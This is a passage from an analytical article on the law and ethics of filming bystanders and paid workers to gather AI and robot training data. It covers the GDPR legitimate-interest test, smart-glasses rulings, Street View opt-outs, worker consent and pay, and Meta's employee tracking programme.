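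Suppose a robotics company pays a barista to wear a head camera during her shifts so that it can train a robot to make coffee and clear tables. She and the café's owner have agreed to this, but the customers have not. The company must pass all three steps of the test, and should document its reasoning before recording begins.

The easy step is showing a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB says that building a conversational assistant can qualify, and teaching a robot to clear tables is at least as definite. "Improving our AI" would be too vague. Keeping the footage in case it proves useful would be too speculative, which is also why Google's engineer could not justify the payload data.

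The necessity test requires that the footage serve the purpose and that no less intrusive method would work. The café plan has difficulty meeting this test because the barista could make coffee and clear tables before opening time, with nobody else in the room. A robot could learn most of what it needs to know about handling cups from that footage, but not how to move among people who stand up suddenly or leave a bag in the way. If the company wants a robot for use during opening hours, it has a reason to film some customers, though not for entire shifts.

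The opinion compares the plan with alternatives that would work "just as effectively", which favours the company, since staged scenes are rarely quite as good as real ones. But in a footnote the Board also quotes an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who said in an earlier case that an alternative need only perform adequately. A company that wants to be safe should prepare for this stricter reading. It could hire people to play customers and run a pilot to see whether footage of real customers makes a difference.

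Even if the use is necessary, the company can't rely on this ground when the customers' interests and rights outweigh its own. The Board asks regulators to look at the nature of the data, the number of people affected, whether they include children, and what could happen to them as a result. A recording of a man's face in a café at a known time reveals where he was and whom he was with. The opinion lists location data among the types of data that can have a serious impact.

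Much depends on what the customers could reasonably expect. They know that other people can see them and may expect to appear in the background of a tourist's photograph, but few would expect to appear in a robot's training data. They have no relationship with the developer and have probably never heard of it. A paragraph in the company's online privacy policy would not change this, because the EDPB does not consider publishing information enough to create an expectation.

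The company can improve its position with safeguards, but only those that go beyond what the GDPR already demands count as extra weight in the balance. For the café, these could include:

- pointing the camera down at the counter and blurring faces on the device, before anyone at the company can see them;
- waiting, say, 30 days between recording and training, so that customers have time to object;
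- removing any customer who asks, without requiring a reason.

The last two conflict with the advice to record as little as possible. If the company stores its clips without a date or place, it cannot find the ones that show a customer who objects. One solution is to keep a separate log of when and where each recording was made, restrict it to the staff who handle objections, and delete it when the waiting period ends.

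With those safeguards and only a few hours of filming, the company has a reasonable case, though a regulator could still disagree. Recording full shifts with sound and visible faces would probably fail the second and third steps. Filming before opening is by far the safest plan, and it has very little downside for most of the robot's skills.

In September 2026, Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that Meta generally cannot justify training AI on conversations with its camera glasses' assistant if they include other people's faces or voices, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*. The glasses' warning light was often too dim to notice, so a silent, blurred recording in a café with a notice on the door is a stronger case than the one Hamburg rejected. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses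 Footage*, reports that Dutch groups have asked a judge in Amsterdam to stop Meta training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The groups expect a ruling by 24 December.

Under the GDPR, a developer relying on legitimate interest also needs a separate exception to process special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. Video constantly raises this problem because people's clothes and bodies reveal such information. The Board's older guidance on video cameras treats footage showing a wheelchair as ordinary personal data unless someone uses it to draw conclusions about health. A developer that adds labels describing the people in its videos could easily turn its footage into special category data.

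### When the wearer is exempt and the company is not

The barista works for money, so the GDPR covers her recordings. A tourist who films the same café for his family needs no legal ground, because the household exemption excludes purely personal activities from the GDPR.

The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, sets out when people who wear camera glasses need a legal ground to record. The statement is preliminary and does not bind courts, but it is the closest thing to a common European position on wearable cameras. A wearer is exempt if he shares a video only with a friend or relative, or uses the glasses to translate a menu for himself. If he posts the video on a public account or wears the glasses for professional or political purposes, he becomes a controller and needs a legal ground, as a company would.

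The Board relies on three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer put details about her colleagues on a website, and in *Buivids* (2019), a Latvian man posted a video of police officers on YouTube. Neither was exempt, because anyone on the internet could see what they had published. *Ryneš* (2014) makes it harder to argue that someone wearing a recording device is exempt. František Ryneš fixed a camera to his house in the Czech Republic after repeated attacks, and it also covered the public footpath. He published nothing, yet the court held that filming the footpath was not a purely household activity. Someone whose glasses record continuously on the street looks more like Ryneš than like a tourist taking a picture. The Board leaves such cases to be judged on their circumstances.

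The exemption covers the wearer, but the GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for household recording. If the tourist asks his glasses what is on the next table, and the provider's AI analyses an image with other customers in it, the EDPB says the provider may be a controller, alone or jointly with others. If so, the provider needs its own legal ground for processing those customers' data. The EDPB added in its announcement that neither the maker nor the provider of a linked service can transfer its obligations to users. A clause telling wearers to ask everyone's permission therefore does not give the company a legal ground.

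A family video that stays in the family does little harm, and few people want regulators policing holiday films. But when a company collects such videos from a million families to train a model, that is no longer a household activity, however personal each recording was. So it makes sense for the rule to exempt the person holding the camera and not a distant company, even if this can look backwards.

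Hamburg seems stricter with wearers than the Board, since according to PPC Land it concluded that they are responsible for getting bystanders' permission. The difference may matter less to AI developers than to wearers, because on either view a developer that receives the footage for its own purposes has to justify using it, and the exemption doesn't cover a contributor paid to record.

### The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

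The EU may soon change the legitimate interest test for AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. One of them, a new Article 88c of the GDPR, would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A note from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, lists the proposed article's safeguards, including more transparency and an unconditional right to object. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets.

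Member states initially opposed the new article in a compromise text from April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their position was stricter than that of the EU's own data protection authorities, which had supported the idea in February if it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated, Latvia objected that a special rule for one technology would undermine a law meant to treat all technologies alike.

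By October the governments had changed their minds. They agreed their position on 21 October and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, the full text is the 179-page Council document 14756/26. The Commission's original is document 15698/25. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the AI provision, now Article 88bis, in detail.

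| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI training | Possible, but disputed | Confirmed in a new article | Confirmed in a new article |
| Right to object | The person gives reasons, and the company may continue if it has compelling grounds | Unconditional | As today |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Needs one of the existing exceptions | New exception | New exception for incidental remnants only, which the company must delete if it finds them, or keep out of outputs and away from third parties if it can't |

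The right to object matters most to bystanders. Current law requires a café customer who doesn't want to help train a robot to explain what is special about her situation, which she might struggle to do. The Commission's text would remove that requirement. A developer can already let her object without such an explanation as a voluntary safeguard, and under the Board's 2024 opinion, this counts in the developer's favour.

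Supporters want to end the uncertainty over a legal ground that AI companies already use. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, said the package would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommends adopting Article 88c and criticizes regulators who resist any limit on what counts as personal data.

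The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the new article would make almost any use of personal data lawful in the context of AI, including data about people who were never an AI company's customers. It dismisses the Council's safeguards because the GDPR already imposes those duties elsewhere. It also expects the largest companies to gain most, since they hold the most data.

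The dispute is about whether the new article would leave the balancing test intact. Cornelißen thinks it would, because the article refers to the existing legal ground, which includes the test. This is the more natural reading of the text as he describes it, and noyb's claim that such processing would automatically be lawful goes too far. But noyb has a point about the practical effect. If the law names AI training as a use that legitimate interest can support, a regulator will find it harder to refuse the café plan, even if the same three steps apply.

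The Council would also add an article on pseudonymised data, meaning data stripped of direct identifiers so that only someone with additional information can tell whom they concern. Video with visible faces would not qualify. Cornelißen writes that pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. A lab that bought well-blurred video might then need no legal ground, though the supplier that held the originals still would.

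None of this is law yet, so a developer that starts recording now has to pass the current test. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb lists Germany as a supporter. Rudl's account is probably right, since it is more specific and gives some of Germany's reasons. The European Parliament has no position so far. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps in Parliament still far apart in early October, and Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate a final text with the Council.

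Under either version, people can object only if they know they were recorded. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who runs the German campaign group HateAid, described this to Soares as the first hurdle for anyone filmed by camera glasses. A customer who never noticed the barista's camera wouldn't know to object or which company to ask.

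## Telling people they will be recorded, and letting them refuse

Someone who doesn't want to be recorded needs enough warning to act and a way to refuse. Mapping companies should have found this easier than AI developers do, because they chose their routes in advance and could announce them. Even so, Google and European regulators argued for years about how much warning residents should get.

### How residents learned that a mapping car was coming

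The car had a camera on a mast and often Google's name on the side, which gave people some warning but very little time to react. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car covers 40 metres in less than five seconds, so a pedestrian who noticed it could at best turn away.

Google's German website also listed, up to two months ahead, the towns and districts it planned to photograph. Only people who already knew about the list would look for it, and it was too vague to be of much use, since a resident who read that cars would visit Cologne in the next two months couldn't stay indoors until they had gone. In 2010, EU data protection authorities asked Google to warn local residents before sending the cars, and a year later the Polish authority asked it to say when it would photograph a given area.

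Italy set more specific rules. In October 2010, its data protection authority told Google to put clear signs on its cars and to list the places they would visit, down to the neighbourhood in large cities, on its website three days ahead. Google also had to announce the visits in local newspapers and on local radio, which could reach people who never looked at its website. People who did not recognise a car could not choose to stay out of the picture, and the authority later fined Google €1 million because its cars had driven around Italy in 2010 without being clearly recognisable.

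In February 2009, Google promised to notify local governments in Japan before photographing streets. A city office can raise concerns about a school or a shelter that Google might never hear from a single resident. But residents won't know about the photographing unless officials tell them.

In May 2009, Greece's data protection authority stopped Google's Street View cars until the company explained how it would inform people of their rights and how long it would keep the pictures. The government allowed the service in January 2010, provided that Google protected privacy adequately, but Greek streets did not appear on Street View until June 2014. A halt gives a regulator much more leverage than a request does, but it also delays the service for everyone who wants it.

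None of these measures let a resident refuse. Someone who read the notice could close the curtains or move her car, but she could not tell Google to leave out her house.

### Germany's opt-out

German residents could refuse to have their homes shown, but only after the cars had photographed them. Google agreed with Hamburg's data protection authority, which supervised its German office, to accept objections before publishing any images. It also agreed to obscure the objectors' buildings in its raw footage, so that no clear copy remained.

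Google opened an online form for blurring requests in August 2010, about three months before the launch. An owner or tenant entered the address, marked the building on an aerial picture and described it, so that Google could find the right façade. Google then posted a code to the address, and the applicant typed it in to confirm the request. This made it hard for strangers to blur other people's homes, and nobody had to send Google a copy of an identity card. People could also object by letter. Google first allowed four weeks for online requests, then extended this to eight after politicians complained that it was too short.

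By October, 244,237 households had applied to have their homes blurred, about two-thirds of them online. They made up 2.9% of the roughly 8.5 million households in the 20 cities where Google planned to launch. When the pictures appeared in November, Google had blurred the objectors' buildings from the pavement to the roof.

### What the opt-out achieved and cost

Nearly a quarter of a million households kept their homes out of Street View without giving a reason or hiring a lawyer. That is a substantial achievement, and Google still launched the service. But the other 97% did not necessarily agree to appear. Some will have missed the deadline, and others may have disliked Street View, but not enough to fill in a form and wait for a letter. The opt-out was in the national news for weeks, however, so people not knowing about it probably explains less of the low share than it would for a little-known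 scheme.

The most common complaint was that one tenant could have a whole building blurred, against the wishes of the neighbours or of a shop on the ground floor. In cities where most people live in flats, the share of buildings blurred was therefore likely to be well above 2.9%. If each household in a block of ten flats has a 2.9% chance of objecting, independently of the others, there is about a 25% chance that at least one will. Objectors probably clustered in certain buildings, which would bring the true share below 25%.

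This conflict has no neat solution. Requiring a majority of tenants to object would leave the person with the strongest reason to hide, such as a woman whose former partner is looking for her, dependent on her neighbours. Blurring only her windows would draw attention to her flat. Google's rule was crude, but it favoured the person who could be harmed.

Blurring a house also drew attention to it. In Essen, people threw eggs at some blurred homes and left notes reading "Google's cool". The opt-out bound only Google, so anyone else could still photograph the same house and post the picture.

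The biggest setback came in 2011, when Google stopped taking new Street View pictures in Germany. The 20 cities kept their ageing pictures for more than twelve years, while most of the country had none. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the opt-out, because it began in the same year as the dispute over Wi-Fi payload data. In July 2023, Google replaced the old pictures with new ones taken in 2022. It did not carry over the old requests, so households that still objected had to apply again. There is a case for this, since many of the original applicants had moved, but a family that had not moved could easily assume that its blur was permanent. A developer that accepts refusals should say from the start how long they last.

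The German scheme worked because a house has a fixed address. Google could find the building from the form and verify the applicant by post. A customer who walks through the background of a training video has no such link to the footage, so the developer needs something like the café's separate log to find her in it.

The gap between recording and use is the part that transfers best to AI training. Google could honour a request because it had not yet published the pictures. Removing someone after training is much harder, so a developer can likewise hold its footage back for a few weeks while people object, as in the café example.

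### When the camera is worn

Nobody publishes a schedule of when and where camera glasses will record. Meta sold seven million pairs in 2025, according to Euractiv's *Hambourg s'apprête à interdire les lunettes connectées dans les transports en commun*, and their owners may start recording at any moment. A bystander's main warning is a small light on the frame.

That light is easy to miss. EenVandaag's *Wat als je 'stiekem' gefilmd blijkt door een camerabril?* (2026) points out that the glasses look more and more like ordinary ones. A person who doesn't realise they contain a camera has no reason to look for a light.

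*Verkaufsstopp gefordert* (2026) reports that HateAid wants shops to stop selling Meta's glasses. Hamburg's data protection authority criticised the light on the glasses as too dim and especially hard to see outdoors and in direct sunlight, according to TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'*.

The Federal Network Agency, another German regulator, disagrees. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the agency sees no basis at present for banning the glasses because the light makes recording recognisable. The agency was deciding whether it could ban a product, while the Hamburg authority was looking at privacy. Hamburg's finding is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether bystanders will notice the recording.

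Wearers can also hide the light. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), examined six models and published the results on 19 November 2026. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) reports that the lights on nearly all of them were hard to see and easy to tape over. Most of the glasses kept filming with the light covered, although their makers said this was impossible. TechRadar had earlier found that new software for Meta's glasses fixed this problem. Both results may be right, since one maker's update doesn't fix other brands' glasses, or glasses whose owners haven't installed it.

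Even a bright light that nobody can cover would leave problems. Bystanders see it only once recording has begun. People behind the wearer can't see the light, but the microphone still picks them up. The light also doesn't show where the footage is going, whereas someone who saw a marked mapping car at least knew which company to complain to. Asking the wearer may not help, because the AP found that users get too little information about which companies receive their data.

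Phones are easier to notice than camera glasses because people usually have to hold them up to film. Aestumanda (2026), a disabled writer who relies on smart glasses, points out that people have learned to recognise a phone aimed at them but don't yet check a stranger's glasses for a light. They may learn in time. Many people already worry about smart glasses in general, but that doesn't help them spot a particular pair. In a French survey by CNIL in January 2026, 67% of respondents thought smart glasses threatened privacy.

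A developer that pays people to film can do much better than this, because it can plan the recording. It can issue a large, brightly coloured camera rather than one that looks like spectacles, and a vest with the company's name on it. In the café, it can put a sign on the door with the filming hours and an address for objections, so customers can read it before they come in. Someone filming at home can tell her flatmates the day before. The main drawback is that people behave less naturally when they know about a camera. This matters little when the robot is learning to load a dishwasher, but more when it is learning to move through a crowd.

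### Refusing by place

If people can't spot the camera, the owner of a building can refuse recording on their behalf. On 22 September 2026, the AP said that a recording light was not enough to inform people, and it advised places such as hospitals, courts and religious buildings to ban camera glasses in their house rules (Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026)). In November, it advised venue owners and managers in general to ban wearing the glasses as well as using them.

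Hamburg's parliament passed a motion on 2 September to ban smart glasses with cameras on public transport and in swimming pools and saunas. The Social Democrats and Greens who proposed it argued that many people have to take the bus or train every day, and that swimmers should be able to count on their privacy. The parliament also wants national rules that make recording clearly visible. Die Zeit's *Potsdam soll smarte Brillen mit Kameras in Bädern verbieten* (2026) reports similar plans for Potsdam's pools.

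The idea predates the current glasses. Some bars banned Google Glass, an early pair of smart glasses, in 2013, before Google had officially released it (Novak, 2026, *Did Google Glass Wearers Actually Get Punched in the Face?*). In street mapping, North Oaks, a Minnesota city whose streets are all privately owned, got Google to take down its pictures of the city. The US Department of Defense barred Street View from military bases, and Google removed domestic violence shelters from the service before the launch. Shelter residents didn't have to apply for removal, which matters when applying would reveal where someone lives.

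A venue ban protects people who have never heard of camera glasses, and a customer who notices a pair can complain to staff instead of confronting the wearer. A ban on wearing camera glasses is also easier to enforce than a ban on filming, because staff don't have to see whether a small light is on. They still have to recognise the glasses, which gets harder as the glasses look more like ordinary ones.

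The strictest rule can also harm people who need the glasses. If a receptionist asks someone to take off camera glasses with prescription lenses, she may not be able to see. The AP acknowledges that the glasses can help people with poor sight or limited literacy understand their surroundings, and Aestumanda objects that much of the debate treats such benefits as trivial. A hospital could allow assistive use while keeping cameras out of changing rooms and wards, but its staff would then have to distinguish a wearer having a sign read aloud from one filming the waiting room.

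Nobody can set house rules for the pavement. The AP also does not think bans are enough on their own. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said that simply banning everything gives some breathing space at first but cannot last. Bits of Freedom's *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026) criticises the regulator for leaving the glasses on the market despite the dangers it found.

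The owner of a place may also have different interests from the people in it. A café owner who lets a robotics company film has agreed to the cameras, so his customers can't rely on his house rules to keep the cameras out. The same problem arises with Figure's arrangement to record in Brookfield's buildings. A landlord who can refuse on his tenants' behalf can also be paid to agree. Developers should treat the owner's permission as permission to enter, and still give everyone inside a way to refuse to be recorded.

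### Refusals that a device can read

A device could also check automatically whether someone has refused to be recorded. Google introduced a simple version of this for Wi-Fi in November 2011. People could keep their network out of Google's location database by adding "_nomap" to the end of its name. They didn't need to know when a car would pass, but they had to know about the option and reconnect every device to the renamed network. Other companies could also ignore the name.

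A swimming pool could broadcast a short-range radio signal that makes any camera glasses in range stop recording. Staff wouldn't have to recognise the glasses, and wearers could still have a menu read aloud if the maker allowed that function to run without saving or sending images. This would work only if every maker built glasses that obey the signal and wearers couldn't turn that feature off, which probably requires a law or a common standard.

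An opt-out tied to a person is riskier than one tied to a place. A tag that broadcasts "do not record me" could let others track its owner. A register of the faces of people who had refused would be worse, because the software would have to measure every face in view to check for a match.

| Option | Does the person learn of the recording in time? | Can they act without finding the wearer? | Where it fails |
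|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Yes, if it reaches them and gives a place and time | Yes, by staying away or objecting to the company | Recordings that nobody planned |
| Visible signal | Usually not, because it starts with the recording | Only by turning away or leaving | Small or covered lights, and people behind the wearer |
| Venue ban | They don't need to, if wearers comply | Yes, through staff | Streets, unrecognised glasses, and owners who want the footage |
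| Machine-readable refusal | They don't need to, if the device obeys | Yes | Makers that ignore it, and signals that identify a person |

For a planned collection programme, the best choice is advance notice, plus a delay before training so that people who missed the sign can still refuse. This costs little and doesn't depend on anyone outside the developer. For camera glasses that people buy for themselves, venue bans are the most practical protection available now in places such as pools and hospitals. A clear recording light is worth having everywhere, but it is a poor substitute for advance notice or a venue ban.

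### How failure at this step shows

People who don't know they are being filmed often find out only when they see themselves online. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) describe men who use smart glasses to film women secretly, including at work, at the gym and in swimwear at the beach, and then post the footage. GMX's *Smart glasses give men the opportunity to 'stalk and harass' women* reports that the team examined 350 Instagram videos from "pick-up" creators and classed about 60% as showing potential harassment. The researchers chose creators who specialise in approaching women, so the figure doesn't measure how most owners use their glasses.

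By that stage, people can no longer refuse, and EenVandaag warns that someone whose picture has appeared online has limited options. *AP says sharing images from Meta glasses is not allowed* (Quell, 2026) reports the AP's position that a wearer may not share recognisable pictures of other people without their permission. That rule helps only if the person pictured finds the picture and can work out who posted it.

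Developers rarely publish their training footage, so the people in it won't come across it by chance. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that bystanders don't mind being filmed. In Germany, after weeks of publicity, 2.9% of eligible households objected to Google Street View. At that rate, 100,000 filmed strangers would make about 2,900 objections. Fewer people might object to unpublished footage, but developers who film that many people and receive no objections should suspect that their notices aren't reaching anyone.

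The developer can check whether its notice works by asking people, as they leave a place where it has been filming, whether they noticed the sign and know how to object. If only five of 50 café customers say yes to both, the notice has failed. It is better to find that out on the first day of filming than after training.

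## Getting valid agreement from workers and paid contributors

Google paid its Street View drivers to record other people and did not need data on how the drivers worked. When a robot developer pays a seamstress to wear a camera, it wants to record her movements, and the resulting model may one day do part of her job.

Workers and paid contributors are much easier to ask for agreement than bystanders, since the company knows who they are. But they may not feel able to refuse, especially when their employer is asking.

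### What counts as agreement

Consent under the GDPR must be informed, specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A seamstress filmed at work therefore needs to know that the footage will train robots and what kind of company will receive it. If she agrees to that use, her supervisor still can't use the video to check how fast she sews. She must also be able to refuse, or withdraw later, without being penalized.

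Employers usually have trouble with the last condition. According to the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent, employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fear of the consequences. Even if the employer threatens no one, a worker who sees all her colleagues put on cameras can't know whether refusing will count against her when the factory next cuts jobs.

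The guidelines do allow exceptions, and their example involves filming. A film crew comes to an office, and the employer asks the people who sit nearby for consent. Anyone who says no gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves. A garment factory could do the same by running one sewing line without cameras, with the same hours and basic pay. German law also treats an economic advantage for the employee as a sign that consent may be voluntary. A bonus for wearing the camera can therefore help show that consent was voluntary, provided that people who refuse keep their ordinary wage.

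An employer can instead rely on legitimate interest, using the same three-step test as in the café example, but it must tell staff that it is doing so. In 2019, Greece's data protection authority fined PwC's Greek business €150,000, partly because the company had led employees to believe it was relying on their consent when it was not.

Someone who chooses to sign up to a recording platform is in a different position, because filming is the job she applied for. Her contract can be the legal ground for recording her, but only for what the job requires. For example, it would not justify tracking her location between tasks.

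### A factory in Karur

Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. When a reporter met her for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), the factory had told her to wear a GoPro for the third time. She learned from the reporter that the footage would train robots to do her work, which nobody at the factory had explained. She earns $90 a month, or roughly 40 US cents an hour, for working six days a week from about nine to six.

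This was not valid consent by any of the GDPR's standards. She couldn't agree to a use she didn't know about, and she was following an instruction. The factory could have explained the use in a couple of minutes, and it had two chances to do so before the third session.

NPR found that some Indian workers sign up because they earn an hourly fee for the recordings, but many others appear to get no explanation at all. The report is good evidence that some workers are recorded without an explanation, but it gives no count of either group, so it is weak evidence of how common this is.

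India's 2023 data protection act lets employers use personal data without consent for employment purposes. Supplying footage to a robot developer is hard to describe as an employment purpose, but a worker earning 40 cents an hour is unlikely to argue that in court. In practice, she depends for protection on the factory, or on a buyer who asks how the footage was made.

Another company in Karur, Objectways, records some of its footage in a mock three-bedroom house, where a woman chops onions in the kitchen. The people there are at work specifically to make recordings, so it is far easier to tell them what the recordings are for. But a staged kitchen can't show how a real packing line runs, so developers will still want footage from factories.

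### What paid contributors earn

Published pay varies widely. The Chinese figures below come from 易, who also tried one of the platforms. The Index amount is based on totals from 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), and the San Jose rate comes from a job advert by Figure.

| Person recording | Pay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese garment worker | 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour on top of wages | Wears the camera during normal work |
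| Contributor to Mifengpai, the gig platform of the supplier Mifeng | 20 yuan per accepted hour, or up to 45 with a daily bonus | Rents the camera for about 19 to 39 yuan a day |
| Contributor to Figure's Index | About 94 cents per video on average ($15 million for 16 million videos) | Films chores or work in 108 countries |
| Data creator hired by Figure in San Jose | From $30 an hour | One-month contract that may lead to a longer job |

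The headline rate can be misleading. Mifeng's staff told reporters that contributors would earn 45 yuan an hour, but that rate includes the highest bonus. When 易 recorded about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores, the platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan. If the platform accepts 70% of what people record, someone who films for three hours a day would earn 42 yuan at the basic rate and could pay 39 of that in rent. Someone who films for eight hours and gets the top bonus would keep about 213 yuan after rent, or 27 yuan per hour of filming.

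Unpaid time reduces earnings on other platforms too. Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, pays freelancers to write prompts and judge AI models' answers. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a worker in Portugal says the real rate is around $4 an hour when unpaid training and meetings are included.

Footage from portable cameras sells for roughly 100 to 300 yuan an hour in China, so the garment worker's 10 yuan is between 3% and 10% of the price. 易 points out that suppliers spend part of the rest on equipment, cleaning, labelling and footage that customers reject. But the worker has little chance of negotiating a better share if she doesn't know that anyone is selling the footage.

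The difference in pay between Index and the San Jose job is partly due to high Californian wages and Figure's ability to direct an employee's work. It still gives a rough idea of what Figure will pay for recordings when it has to hire someone locally to make them.

### The rights that contributors give up

Contributors also need to know how long a company will keep their recordings and who else may get them. Figure's general privacy policy treats any use of its services as consent to its data practices, according to ConductAtlas' *Consent-by-Use Mechanism*. ConductAtlas also reads the policy as allowing Figure to keep data for as long as it sees a business purpose and to pass the data to any new owner of the company. A user who dislikes a change to the policy is supposed to stop using the service.

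Separate terms for Index could be more generous, but the general policy alone would be a poor basis for recording someone's home. Opening an app isn't clear agreement to a particular use. Leaving the service also doesn't affect videos that Figure already has.

Index complicates this further by letting people hire a gig worker through the platform to clean their home while filming it. The householder can agree to show the home, but only the cleaner can agree to the recording of her work. She should be able to take a cleaning job without the camera at the same rate.

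Shao reports that contributors at Memories.ai accept individual paid recording tasks, so they at least choose what to film. But the company's confidentiality agreements with frontier labs could keep them from learning who has their footage. European law lets a company describe recipients by category when it collects data. But a contributor who later asks who received her data is generally entitled to their names, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023. A supplier with European contributors shouldn't sign a confidentiality agreement that prevents it from naming recipients.

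### When an employer records the computer

Office workers face the same problem with behavioural data. In April 2026, Meta announced that its Model Capability Initiative would record US employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, with occasional screenshots, to train computer-using agents. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta wanted examples of tasks its models did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus.

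Meta's staff knew far more than Kirubakaran did. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) quotes a memo telling staff they could help "simply by doing their daily work". TechTarget reports that Meta also promised to use the data only for training, and not for performance reviews. This was fairly good notice, but nobody could opt out, so there was no consent.

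In the US, employers can generally monitor the computers they provide. Even New York, one of the stricter states, only requires them to notify new employees in writing and have them acknowledge the notice. In the EU, Meta would have needed a legal basis such as legitimate interest, and would have struggled to show that it had to record staff who objected when it could have paid volunteers instead.

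Employees worried that Meta's keystroke-tracking software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. By early June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition against it. Meta then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request. Employees can pause the recording before typing in a card number, but they can't predict when a message about a colleague's illness will arrive.

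Meta suspended the programme later that month, after an engineer found that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) covered the suspension on 22 June. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the data. It has indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. For that to be a real choice, managers shouldn't be able to see who has declined, particularly when the company is planning layoffs.

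The recording of Outlier's freelancers is less clear-cut. On 27 October, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about the platform in four EU countries. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) reports that the allegations include up to 19 trackers and the recording of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers from the Paris collective DiPLab found that they could rebuild a work session from the records and replay it as a video.

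Scale rejects the complaints, and regulators have not ruled on them. The company says that monitoring prevents fraud and keeps payments accurate, that contributors agree to it, and that it doesn't use the monitoring data to train customers' models. If that is right, Outlier's monitoring of people who produce training data differs from Meta's monitoring, which was itself a source of training data.

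However, Scale's defence blurs two legal grounds. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examined the company's notice on screen monitoring, under which a tool captures the screen about once a minute on some projects. The notice relies on legitimate interest and expressly not on consent. Contributors may refuse monitoring and still work on other projects, but they can't do paid sessions on the monitored ones. How serious that loss is depends on how much unmonitored work is available. If nine projects out of ten require monitoring, a freelancer has little choice in practice.

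### Training a possible replacement

Astha Kapoor, who co-founded an Indian institute that studies how technology affects people, told NPR that recording workers without explanation is "exploitation of labor". That is hard to dispute in Karur, where Kirubakaran had developed her skill over ten years in the factory and someone else decided to record it for AI training without telling her.

Paid recording can also be a good deal for workers. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes men and women who earn money by filming housework, which many people would do unpaid anyway. The Chinese garment worker who wears a camera for 208 hours a month would earn an extra 2,080 yuan without working longer, though she told 易 that the device becomes tiring. A ban on such recordings would take that income away from people who may value it more than the privacy they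 give up.

Fair pay for an hour of recording doesn't compensate workers for the possible loss of their jobs. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, foresees agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Some of those employees will reasonably wonder how many reviewers Meta will need. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, also lists training AI to automate jobs among the technology's risks.

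Factory workers in India may have more time before robots replace them. Kapoor and Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, expect robots to cost more than people there. Shankar says his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees or cleaning remote solar panels. But Karur's factories also pack goods for foreign brands, so even if they never use robots, they could lose orders to a richer country where robots pack aprons cheaply.

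A worker who fears being replaced by a robot can't protect her job by refusing to wear a camera. Someone who wore one for 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, would have supplied 0.5% of GR00T 2's 403,000 hours of human video, and the model would be almost as good without her recordings. If she refused, she would lose the bonus and face the same robot. Individual consent, however well informed, can't solve this problem, because each worker has a reason to accept even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

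### Bargaining, royalties and withdrawal

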